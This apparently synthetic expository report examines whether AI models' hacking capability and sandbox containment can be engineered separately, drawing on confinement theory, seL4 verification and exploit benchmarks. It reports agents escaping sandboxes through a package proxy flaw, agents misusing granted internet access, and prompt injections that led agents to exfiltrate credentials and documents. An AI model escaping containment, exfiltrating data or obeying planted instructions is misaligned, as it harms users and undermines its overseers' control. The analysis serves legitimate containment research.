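# Whether offensive cyber capability and containment of AI models can be treated as separate problems

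## What it would mean to treat the two as separate

Organisations that test AI models for hacking skill usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's commands run. The models are large language models, which produce text, and software around the model turns some of that text into commands and feeds back the results. The model and this software together form an agent. In a common type of test, the capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short piece of text on a practice machine, and the agent succeeds if it retrieves the text by finding and using a security flaw.

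The sandbox is itself software and has its own flaws. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, cite surveys that document more than 200 weaknesses in the software behind containers, a very common type of sandbox. Their paper comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Sandboxing*, a page in the manual for AISI's testing framework Inspect, leaves security updates to the user. Inspect checks that the sandbox software has the features it needs, but not that it has been patched. An agent that can pass a hard hacking test may therefore also be able to break out of the sandbox it is being tested in. InfoQ (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped during a hacking benchmark and reached the live systems of another company,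 Hugging Face.

The people who build sandboxes and the people who measure hacking skill have mostly worked on different problems. Whether they can continue to do so depends on how one defines each problem and what "separate" means.

### Capability, propensity and containment

Offensive cyber capability is how well a model can find security flaws and turn them into working attacks when it tries. Propensity is how often a model does something of its own accord. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when trying to do something, and they define propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to guide someone in making a biological weapon and still refrain from doing so.

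Capability and propensity need different tests. A tester measures capability by telling the agent to attack something and counting the successes, and propensity by setting an ordinary task that leaves an opening for misbehaviour and watching what the agent does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that asking the model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it, because an agent at work takes in far more information than a short written scenario contains and acts through tools instead of picking an answer.

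Containment is everything outside the model that limits what its actions can reach. Anthropic's engineering report *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes setting these limits beforehand from supervision, in which someone watches what an agent does and steps in.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop a model from helping with or carrying out harmful cyber work. Anthropic says they only influence what an agent tends to do, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, routine-looking instructions that included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The safeguards checked actions against the user's wishes, so they did not flag instructions the user had supplied.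 Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment could have prevented this, by blocking outgoing traffic and keeping the credential files out of the agent's reach.

Access restriction means limiting who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage if released. Such a restriction changes who can run the model in a sandbox, but doesn't make the sandbox any stronger.

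### Containers, virtual machines and microVMs

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file, start another program or use the network. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, warns in its guide *Isolation Levels* that code which takes over a kernel controls everything running on it.

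| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What stands between the agent and the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | That kernel's own rules about what each program may see and do |
| Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, but only indirectly | A substitute kernel, running as an ordinary program, that answers the agent's requests |
| Virtual machine (VM) | The physical hardware | The VM's own kernel, then a software layer called a hypervisor |
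| MicroVM | The physical hardware | The same two layers, stripped down so that there is less to attack |

In an ordinary container, a flaw in the host's kernel can be enough to let the agent escape, and several sandboxes often share one host. With gVisor, an attack written for the host's kernel reaches gVisor's substitute kernel instead. An agent that takes over a VM's kernel controls only that VM. To go further, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or something the operator has chosen to share across the boundary.

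Operators nearly always give an agent access to something outside its sandbox, because a fully isolated agent is of little use. A University of Cambridge guide describes one microVM product for programming agents. The agent gets the files of the project it is working on and a network connection limited by policy, while the host's other files and running programs, and any secrets not passed in, stay outside the VM. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork first ran in a full VM with a similar arrangement. Only two of that VM's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside its kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control inside the VM. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

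According to Marchand and colleagues, large cloud providers typically rely on microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software uses plain containers because they are fast and widely compatible. Containers can also run inside VMs, and Marchand and colleagues used this setup to test whether agents can break out of containers. They put the hidden text in the VM's file system, so an agent that escaped its container would still be inside the VM.

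A sandbox's strength depends on how it is configured as well as on its type. "A container is a bundle of mechanisms, not a magic security property," according to lecture slides from UT Austin, which compare a container that has no network and read-only files with one whose operator has given it access to the host's entire file system. The second is misconfigured. A mistake in set-up has left its boundary open, so nobody has to break it. AISI has found that such mistakes are easy to make in the tools developers use every day.

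### Tooling, host and network

Asking only whether a model can escape its sandbox is also too narrow, since an agent can do harm without leaving it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to or compromising the host machine. Network isolation controls what the model can reach over a network, including the internet.

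A sandbox can isolate code well and still control network access poorly. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork send a user's documents to a stranger's account. The VM's isolation held, but the documents left through an internet address that the agent was allowed to use because the product needed it, and the filter on outgoing traffic checked only the destination. Anthropic observes that the hypervisor and gVisor have been dependable, while the newer filter it wrote itself failed. Tools can also bypass a sandbox's network rules. Some model providers offer web search that runs on their own computers, where those rules don't apply, so METR tells its users to treat switching it on as granting network access.

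Hacking tests are an awkward case on these axes, because measuring a model's offensive capability well can require the tester to loosen its containment, however good the sandbox is. For many other kinds of work, an operator can take away tools or cut the network and lose little. But a tester measuring how well a model attacks computers has to let it run code, and may also want to give it more access. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access to mirror what a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

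### Three senses of "separate"

Someone who calls offensive cyber capability and containment separate may mean only that they are different properties, which hardly anyone disputes. Capability belongs to the model and containment to its surroundings, and a tester can change either while holding the other fixed, by moving one model from a container to a VM or by running a weak model and a strong one in the same VM. Marchand and colleagues rely on this distinction when they leave monitoring and intrusion detection out of their tests and give the agent no need for stealth, so that the results reflect the model's skill at escaping rather than the defenders' alertness.

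A much stronger claim is that engineers can build containment without measuring what the model can do. An engineer treats the two as separate if they list what an agent may reach (say, only one folder and two internet addresses), pick a sandbox that enforces the list, check that it does, and use it for both this year's model and next year's. An engineer who first looks at the model's scores on hacking tests, then chooses a container for a weak model or a hardened VM for a strong one, is making containment depend on capability. AISI's toolkit suits this second approach because it offers sandboxes of different strengths, up to VMs for high-risk evaluations, and a protocol for choosing among them.

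Both engineers need a threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to be able to do and want. The disagreement is over where the threat model comes from. The AI model's score adds nothing if the first engineer can assume a very able attacker and build for that. But if no affordable sandbox would hold against such an attacker, the engineer has to know how able the actual attacker is.

Treating the two as separate can also mean giving them to different teams, with one measuring capability and another responsible for the sandbox. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a published guide to its evaluation infrastructure, has separate layers called Evaluate and Isolate, and outside researchers can adopt single components without the rest. But AISI describes the purpose of Isolate as matching containment to the risk of the work, and the people who do that need information from those who know the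 risk. After the misuse of internet access in AISI's own tests, several of its teams reworked its security together, changing the design of the evaluations as well as the network controls and monitoring.

Whether different teams handle capability and containment is a separate question from whether containment engineering takes capability into account. Two teams may share a capability score every week, while a single team responsible for both jobs may never look at it. People dispute whether the engineering can ignore capability, and whether the two jobs can safely be given to people who do not talk to each other. The orthogonality objection claims that capability and containment are independent, so each can be worked on alone. It starts from the uncontroversial point that they are different properties and draws a conclusion about engineering.

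### The main positions

Security specialists still disagree about this. In the blog post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes his own part in the debate as mostly an attempt to referee.

One position is that how strong a model's containment needs to be depends on the model's capability. AISI tells users of its toolkit that the sandbox has to be more secure as the model becomes more capable and the stakes of the evaluation rise. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes an experimenter who concluded that an off-the-shelf VM is no longer enough to contain a modern agent with cyber skills.

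Others argue that a sound boundary works regardless of what is inside it. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, a newsletter essay that offers opinion without evidence, argues that with a true sandbox, people must decide whether to trust a specification instead of whether to trust the agent. Anthropic similarly reasons that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker.

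Another view is that what matters is whether the model tries to escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) present a test from Anthropic that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. They describe a move from asking "can it escape" to asking "will it?" Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give a general reason for this move, which is that more depends on what a model tends to do as the number of dangerous things it can do grows.

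Some people hold more than one of these views. O'Rahilly and Kaviani add that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious things once outside. Marchand and colleagues start from the premise that the risk depends on both capability and intent, then set out to measure capability.

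## Theoretical arguments for and against separation

A sandbox is secure only against an attacker with a certain amount of skill, time and access, which its builder specifies in a threat model. Unlike a company that runs a website, a tester who runs an agent in a sandbox chooses the attacker, because the agent is the attacker to plan for. Switching to a newer model can therefore put a more skilled attacker inside the same sandbox. If the sandbox has a flaw that last year's model could not have found but this year's can, it is no longer good enough, even though nobody has changed it.

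The argument for coupling is that a model needs stronger containment as its capability rises. The agent also starts from a better position than most attackers. Marchand and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to break in to run code, because the operator lets it do so from the beginning.

The argument against separation depends on the sandbox having a flaw that a skilled model can find, and on the model looking for it. People who make the orthogonality objection reject one of these assumptions. Some argue that a sandbox without flaws will hold however skilled the model is (the boundary form). Others argue that a skilled model is no danger to a sandbox it never tries to leave (the motive form).

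### From confined programs to confined AI

Computer scientists posed the confinement problem for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, and asked how the customer can keep the program from passing the data to its owner. He wanted to be able to confine "an arbitrary program", so that no program could leak data once confined. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper on agent security, describes running an agent in a container, a microVM or gVisor as the same problem applied to agents.

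Lampson found that a program cannot leak information if it keeps no memory between uses and never calls on any other program. He called this rule "quite impractical", since even opening a file means calling on the operating system. In his examples, a program can leak information by writing it to a file that the program's owner reads later, by hiding it in the bill for its services, or by varying how hard it works the machine so that another program can pick up the message from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the machine's speed a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

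He thought that an operating system could block all of these, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information could leak through it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that an operating system can close the other channels with little overhead, but closing covert ones seems to slow the system down unreasonably.

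Both sides of the present dispute can cite Lampson. His standard applies to any program, however clever, and he stressed that confinement is a constraint on a program and not a property of it, which is the boundary view. But the channels that he and Lipner found hard to close are also the ones that take the most skill to use. Almost any program can write to a file, while sending a message through small changes in a machine's speed takes considerable ingenuity.

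*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than people that does nothing in the world except answer questions. It concludes that controlling even this AI presents "considerable challenges", partly because somebody has to read the answers. In a role-playing experiment, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the part of a boxed AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they stood to lose money by it. Others have repeated the result. Because these were informal games with a human playing the AI, they show only that such persuasion is possible, but this is enough to suggest that containment depends on an AI's ability to persuade as well as its ability to hack.

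*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) brought the discussion closer to ordinary computer security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to be able to test such a system before understanding it, and concluded that the containment would have to hold even if the AI was much more intelligent than expected. They also noted that developers find out whether an AI is safe to test by testing it, and that these tests may themselves be unsafe if the AI can find new security flaws.

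An engineer who chooses a sandbox based on a model's score faces a circular problem, because the model must already have run in a sandbox to get that score. The usual solution is to measure in a stronger sandbox than the model is likely to need, as Marchand and colleagues did by putting their containers inside VMs. But the engineer is then relying on an assumption about the model's capability as an attacker, at least for the first test of each new model.

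Babcock and colleagues sorted containment into light, medium and heavy according to how much it burdens the developer. In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they classed virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes as light. Heavy containment includes letting the AI answer only a few yes/no questions, or housing it in a data centre that is very hard to reach. They listed hacking among the abilities that would help an AI escape, and proposed estimating how well AIs of different levels could find particular kinds of security flaw, so that developers would know which category of containment they needed.

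The argument that the two problems are coupled is partly economic. Babcock and colleagues expected developers racing with competitors to refuse heavy containment because it would slow them down. They also had little confidence in the cheaper options. Every major VM or sandbox product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of them could hold an AI more intelligent than people.

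### What the undecidability result proves

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical proof to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, because doing so would require solving a problem that no algorithm can solve.

Their starting point is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell which is which for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that somebody has written a checker, Harm(R, D), which takes any program R with any input D and always correctly reports whether running it would harm people. From any program T and input I, one can build a new program that has two steps:

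1. Run T on I.
2. If that finishes, do something harmful.

The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so anyone who had the checker could apply it to the new program and learn whether T halts. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible checker, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

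The proof is sound, but this definition requires a controller that stops all harmful behaviour and permits all harmless behaviour. A sandbox with no network connection doesn't meet that requirement, because it stops harmless downloads along with harmful ones, and it doesn't have to predict anything. The proof itself relies on a boundary of this kind. Alfonseca and colleagues treat the first step of the new program as harmless because a Turing machine, the abstract computer on which T runs, is isolated from the outside world.

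The result also concerns all possible programs at once, so it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, compares it to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, even though people can prove individual ones such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved things about an operating system. CSER concedes that a complex AI may still be too hard to predict in practice.

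Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful will have to accept an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, they observed that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident in them for all practical purposes, but it was not obvious to them that the same would be true of a superintelligence.

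The theorem doesn't support treating the two problems as coupled either, because its proof doesn't depend on hacking skill. The program that defeats the checker can be short and simple.

### Boundaries that are correct by construction

People who hold the boundary form of the objection want sandboxes whose boundaries are proven to have no flaws. Attackers succeed by finding and using flaws, so greater skill would not help them against such a boundary, just as greater mathematical talent would not help someone find two even numbers with an odd sum.

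*Containment Verification* (2026), a clear statement of this idea, proposes verifying the software between the AI and everything it can affect, instead of the AI itself. That software is ordinary code, so engineers can prove that it enforces a rule for every action the AI could send it, "independent of the AI's capability, training procedure, or strategy". This avoids the undecidability result because nobody has to predict what the AI will do.

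The guarantee holds only if everything the AI does to the outside world passes through the verified software, and if the rule is about actions and the state of the system rather than the meaning of the AI's words. For example, the software can enforce a rule against writing outside a certain folder, but not a rule against writing anything misleading.

The best-known software of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to the few functions that must run with full control of the machine. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. At usual programming error rates, the larger systems have thousands of faults. seL4 was the first kernel whose code was proved to do what its specification requires. The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500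 lines of code.

That proof rules out whole classes of common flaws, such as writing past the end of allocated memory. Further proofs show that the kernel can keep one program from reading or altering another's data without permission, or from using up resources the other needs. Engineers have also proved that the binary the processor runs matches the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

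All of this depends on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and that the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume that no other device bypasses the processor to write to memory, as many network and storage devices can. They do not cover leaks through timing, the modern version of Lampson's message encoded in the machine's speed. Heiser adds that the verification so far applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

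A skilled attacker can attack an assumption behind the proof. Rowhammer, for example, is a weakness of memory chips in which repeatedly reading the same locations changes data stored nearby. Heiser writes that if someone can make the hardware misbehave like this, "all bets are off". Babcock and colleagues noted that researchers had triggered Rowhammer from inside a web browser's programming language, which is a kind of sandbox. Capability therefore matters wherever an assumption about the hardware is false, although such a weakness is much harder to find than one of the thousands of faults in an ordinary kernel.

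The seL4 proof also makes assumptions about how the kernel is configured. seL4 controls access with tokens, each of which lets a program use one particular thing, such as a stretch of memory or a connection to another program. (Its developers call the tokens "capabilities", a term unrelated to a model's capability.) A program can reach only what its tokens cover, but someone has to decide which tokens each program gets. Slides from the Australian research centre NICTA (2013) list among the proof's assumptions a formal statement of how to configure the kernel for a given policy. If an operator gives an agent a token for the wrong files, seL4 will let the agent use them.

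The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* warns that some proved properties hold only on certain platforms and configurations, and that users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved. The proofs' coverage is growing. For example, the proof that seL4 keeps data confidential on 64-bit Arm processors dates from 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Award-winning technology backed by ground-breaking research*.

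seL4 has held up in at least one public trial. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited participants to take over a drone that ran on it, and nobody succeeded. This is encouraging, but the attackers were people at a conference, with limited time and a system built for one purpose. An agent's sandbox has to support many more kinds of work.

### What an air gap leaves open

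An air gap is a simpler boundary, in which the operator keeps the machine disconnected from all other machines. It requires no proof about software. Because the agent has no network connection to send data over, its hacking skill makes almost no difference to whether it can escape onto the internet.

Babcock and colleagues gave several reasons why physically separating an agent's machine from other systems isn't enough to contain the agent. Separation doesn't protect anything on the agent's side of the gap, so the agent could still falsify its own test results, disable the monitoring, or alter the hardware in a way that outlasts the test. Developers who run into technical problems may also connect the machine to another system without realising it. In principle, a program can also send out radio signals by varying its computations, though preventing this is mostly a military concern.

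Many testers couldn't use a complete air gap. If the model runs on its developer's servers and the sandbox is somewhere else, commands and results have to travel between them. Even when everything is in one room, somebody eventually takes the results out.

### Useful work needs channels

Lampson's objection to total isolation applies more strongly to agents than it did to the programs of 1973. An agent that writes software needs to install packages of ready-made code. Most agents need files to work on and a way to return files. Many need a network, and nearly all produce output that a person will read. The operator has to open a channel for each of these, and the proof for a kernel does not cover the software at the other end.

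An operator can cut an agent off from the internet and provide a proxy, a go-between program that fetches approved software packages for it. But the proxy has a network connection and accepts requests from the agent, so a flaw in the proxy can give the agent a way out. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, notes that the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 did so through a flaw in a package proxy, the only exit from their test environment.

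Files can also carry attacks. Babcock and colleagues gave the example of an AI that may only output images but could still make one that exploits a flaw in the software used to open it. A verified kernel would pass the image along unchanged, as its specification requires.

An agent can sometimes reach other systems without exploiting a flaw. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, found that in most of the recent incidents it examined, the agent used network access that someone had given it on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. Hacking skill can still matter in such cases because it affects what the agent can do to the systems it reaches.

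Alhindi's own work shows that a verified kernel can still help. He built a system on seL4 in which every agent and tool runs in its own isolated compartment and every tool use requires a token. He tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tests that hide an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. A kernel can't be expected to prevent every such attack, though, because a tricked agent can misuse access that it needs for its job.

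Engineers could try to verify the channels as well. Heiser describes a system built on seL4 from components that mostly have fewer than 500 lines each, and says that early attempts to verify such components automatically look feasible. seL4 itself provides no files, networking or device drivers, so developers have to write or borrow them. They can run Linux in a VM on seL4, which protects everything outside the VM but doesn't fix the faults in Linux. According to a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

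The boundary form of the argument is correct for a boundary with no flaws, and engineers can come close to building one for a small kernel with a clear specification. For a whole sandbox that does useful work, verification reduces the number of places where an attacker's skill matters, but the assumptions and the channels remain. A strong model might be able to exploit one of these even if a weak one could not, so an engineer who has verified the kernel still has to ask how capable the model inside will be.

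### Ability and aims

The motive form of the objection resembles the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent agent might aim only to cure diseases, or only to count grains of sand.

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a high score on hacking tests doesn't show whether a model aims to escape. The thesis is about which combinations of capability and goals are possible, not which ones developers actually produce. Even if it is true, training that makes a model better at hacking might also make it more persistent when something blocks its way.

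A model may also break out as a means to some other end. Babcock and colleagues described an imaginary AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and has no goal except a high score. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number the game can store. A capable AI might discover the same bugs, then find that the software running the game can record even larger numbers and use a flaw in that software to obtain one. The AI would then be running code on somebody's server. Its goal would still be the same harmless one, and it would have got out because it was good enough at finding bugs.

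Babcock and colleagues (2017) relied on a more general idea, that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to develop subgoals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. Breaking out of a sandbox could serve many of these subgoals. They said that the idea might be false but would still be useful as a worst case. It is a conjecture about hypothetical systems, and testers have to find out by experiment whether today's models try to leave their sandboxes without being asked.

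The motive to break out can also come from outside the model. A user can tell an agent to do it, or an attacker can hide the instruction in a file. In a hacking test, the tester tells the agent to attack a practice machine and relies on it not to go beyond that machine.

The motive form therefore works only for a model that would not try to escape, whatever its task and whoever instructed it. Anyone who could be sure of this would have little need for a sandbox. Babcock and colleagues similarly wrote that an AI that had learned human values and accepted correction would not need containment, but that developers were very unlikely to succeed in building one on the first try.

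### Runs, attempts and successes

A short calculation brings the two forms of the objection together:

**expected breaches = runs × chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds**

Suppose that testers run an agent 10,000 times and it tries to break out in 1% of the runs, or 100 times. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the testers should expect 0.1 breaches. If they switch to a model that tries just as often but succeeds in 40% of its attempts, they should expect 40 breaches. The best of the models that Marchand and colleagues first tested escaped about 40% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty. The table shows some variations, with the last column calculated on the assumption that the runs are independent.

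| Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected breaches in 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 1% | 40% | 40 | Almost 100% |
| 0.0025% | 40% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 0% | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The objection holds in the last two rows. If the model never attempts a breach, or if no attempt can succeed, the expected number of breaches is zero, and it stays zero as long as greater capability doesn't change whichever chance is zero. A very small chance is not enough, because with any attempt rate above zero, raising the success rate 400-fold raises the expected number of breaches 400-fold.

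Developers could in theory offset the model's greater hacking skill by making it attempt breaches less often. To get back to 0.1 expected breaches, they would have to cut the attempt rate from 1% to 0.0025%, or one run in 40,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 test runs with no attempts, and the test runs would have to resemble the real ones.

The formula also shows why the people who work on a model's behaviour need to know how strong the sandbox is. Halving the attempt rate always halves the expected breaches, but that prevents 0.05 breaches for the weaker hacker in the first row and 20 for the stronger one in the second.

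The calculation held the attempt rate at 1% while the success rate rose, but there is no theoretical reason for the attempt rate to stay constant. A more skilled model may attempt breaches more often because it finds openings that a weaker one would miss, or less often because it completes more of its tasks by permitted means. Doubling the attempt rate would raise the expected number of breaches from 40 to 80, while cutting it to 0.1% would lower the number to 4.

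Multiplying a model's average attempt rate by its average success rate can mislead, because the formula requires the success rate in the runs where the model chooses to try. Testers usually measure success by telling the model to try every time, and the runs it would choose may be easier. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 runs the sandbox is misconfigured so that any attempt succeeds, and that in the rest one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A model told to try every time would get out in about 1.1% of runs. If it instead chose to try in 100 runs at random, the testers should expect about one breach. But if it tried only in the 100 misconfigured runs because it noticed the flaw, there would be 100 breaches.

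## Measurements of offensive cyber capability

To estimate how often a model's attempts to breach its sandbox would succeed, an engineer needs to know how well the model can attack software. Testers measure this in several ways, but most of these tests use targets other than sandboxes, so the engineer has to work out which results also apply to sandboxes.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, making the tests harder as the models improved. It began with questions in a chat, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and then built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

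Until April 2025, no model could complete any task at the expert level, the highest of the four difficulty levels in AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. This was an average over five attempts, each limited to at most 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

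Another test of the same model could easily give a score a few points higher or lower. With only five attempts, chance can affect the score, and a different token budget would change it. AISI has also tested two versions of Mythos Preview, so two scores under that name may be for slightly different models.

Each task tests a specific skill in isolation, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. An engineer can use a high score to judge roughly what class of attacker to plan for, but not whether the model could get out of a particular sandbox, which may take skills that the tasks don't cover.

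### Finding flaws

To break out of a correctly configured sandbox, an agent has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Some benchmarks test only the first part. *CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent the description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The agents sometimes triggered a different flaw by accident, and some of these were zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. When the agents searched freely through 431 open-source projects, they found 25 more zero-days.

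Models have become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, on 1,829 previously published flaws. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, so finding new flaws is better evidence of capability. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

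### Writing exploits

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public benchmark for exploit writing was hard enough to measure the model. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) has 898 tasks drawn from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel, and 185 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers.

In each task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. Only code with those privileges can read the flag, a piece of hidden text. Software often has several flaws, so a second agent, the judge, reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the first agent used the intended one. Wang and colleagues tested two judges on 58 attempts that people had labelled. One judge agreed with the human labels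 on all 58 attempts and the other on 56.

Wang and colleagues ran all the tasks with standard defences off, then reran the solved ones with the defences on. One of these defences places a program's data at random memory addresses, so an attacker cannot predict where it is.

| Model | Flags retrieved | Tasks solved through the intended flaw | Still solved with defences on | Kernel tasks solved | Kernel tasks still solved with defences on |
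|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best model solved about 17% of the tasks, and the defences stopped most of the exploits that had worked. Mythos Preview received some extra instructions, but these are unlikely to explain its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6.

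The kernel tasks are the most informative for someone building a sandbox. In each one, the agent's process runs in a sandbox inside a VM, and the agent can retrieve the flag only by taking over the VM's kernel. An agent in an ordinary container could reach its host in the same way. The results suggest that the best models of spring 2026 could sometimes escape from a container if the host's kernel had a known, unpatched flaw, even with the standard defences on. They are much weaker evidence about VMs, because ExploitGym has no category for hypervisors.

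The number of flags matters more for containment than the number of tasks solved, because a sandbox fails regardless of which flaw the agent uses. GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 flags without using the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview retrieved 69. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it decided that the flaw it had been given was unusable and looked for others. Wang and colleagues reasonably left these flags out of their main score, since they wanted to compare models on the same problem.

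The attempts were also cheap. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark and about $260 for each task it solved.

These figures no longer reflect the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym and almost every other cyber test in the document. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

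### Cyber ranges

A real attack on a company usually takes dozens of steps across several machines. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all of them.

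Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint was also the first model to solve AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

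An engineer who chose a sandbox based on the first checkpoint's score would have underestimated the second checkpoint's capability, even though both had the same name. Teams that match containment to capability therefore need to test new checkpoints as well as new models.

The ranges assume the attacker already has access to the network, so they measure what an agent could do after leaving its sandbox. Engineers can use them to decide which systems should share a network with the sandbox and to estimate the damage if the sandbox fails.

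### How fast capability is growing

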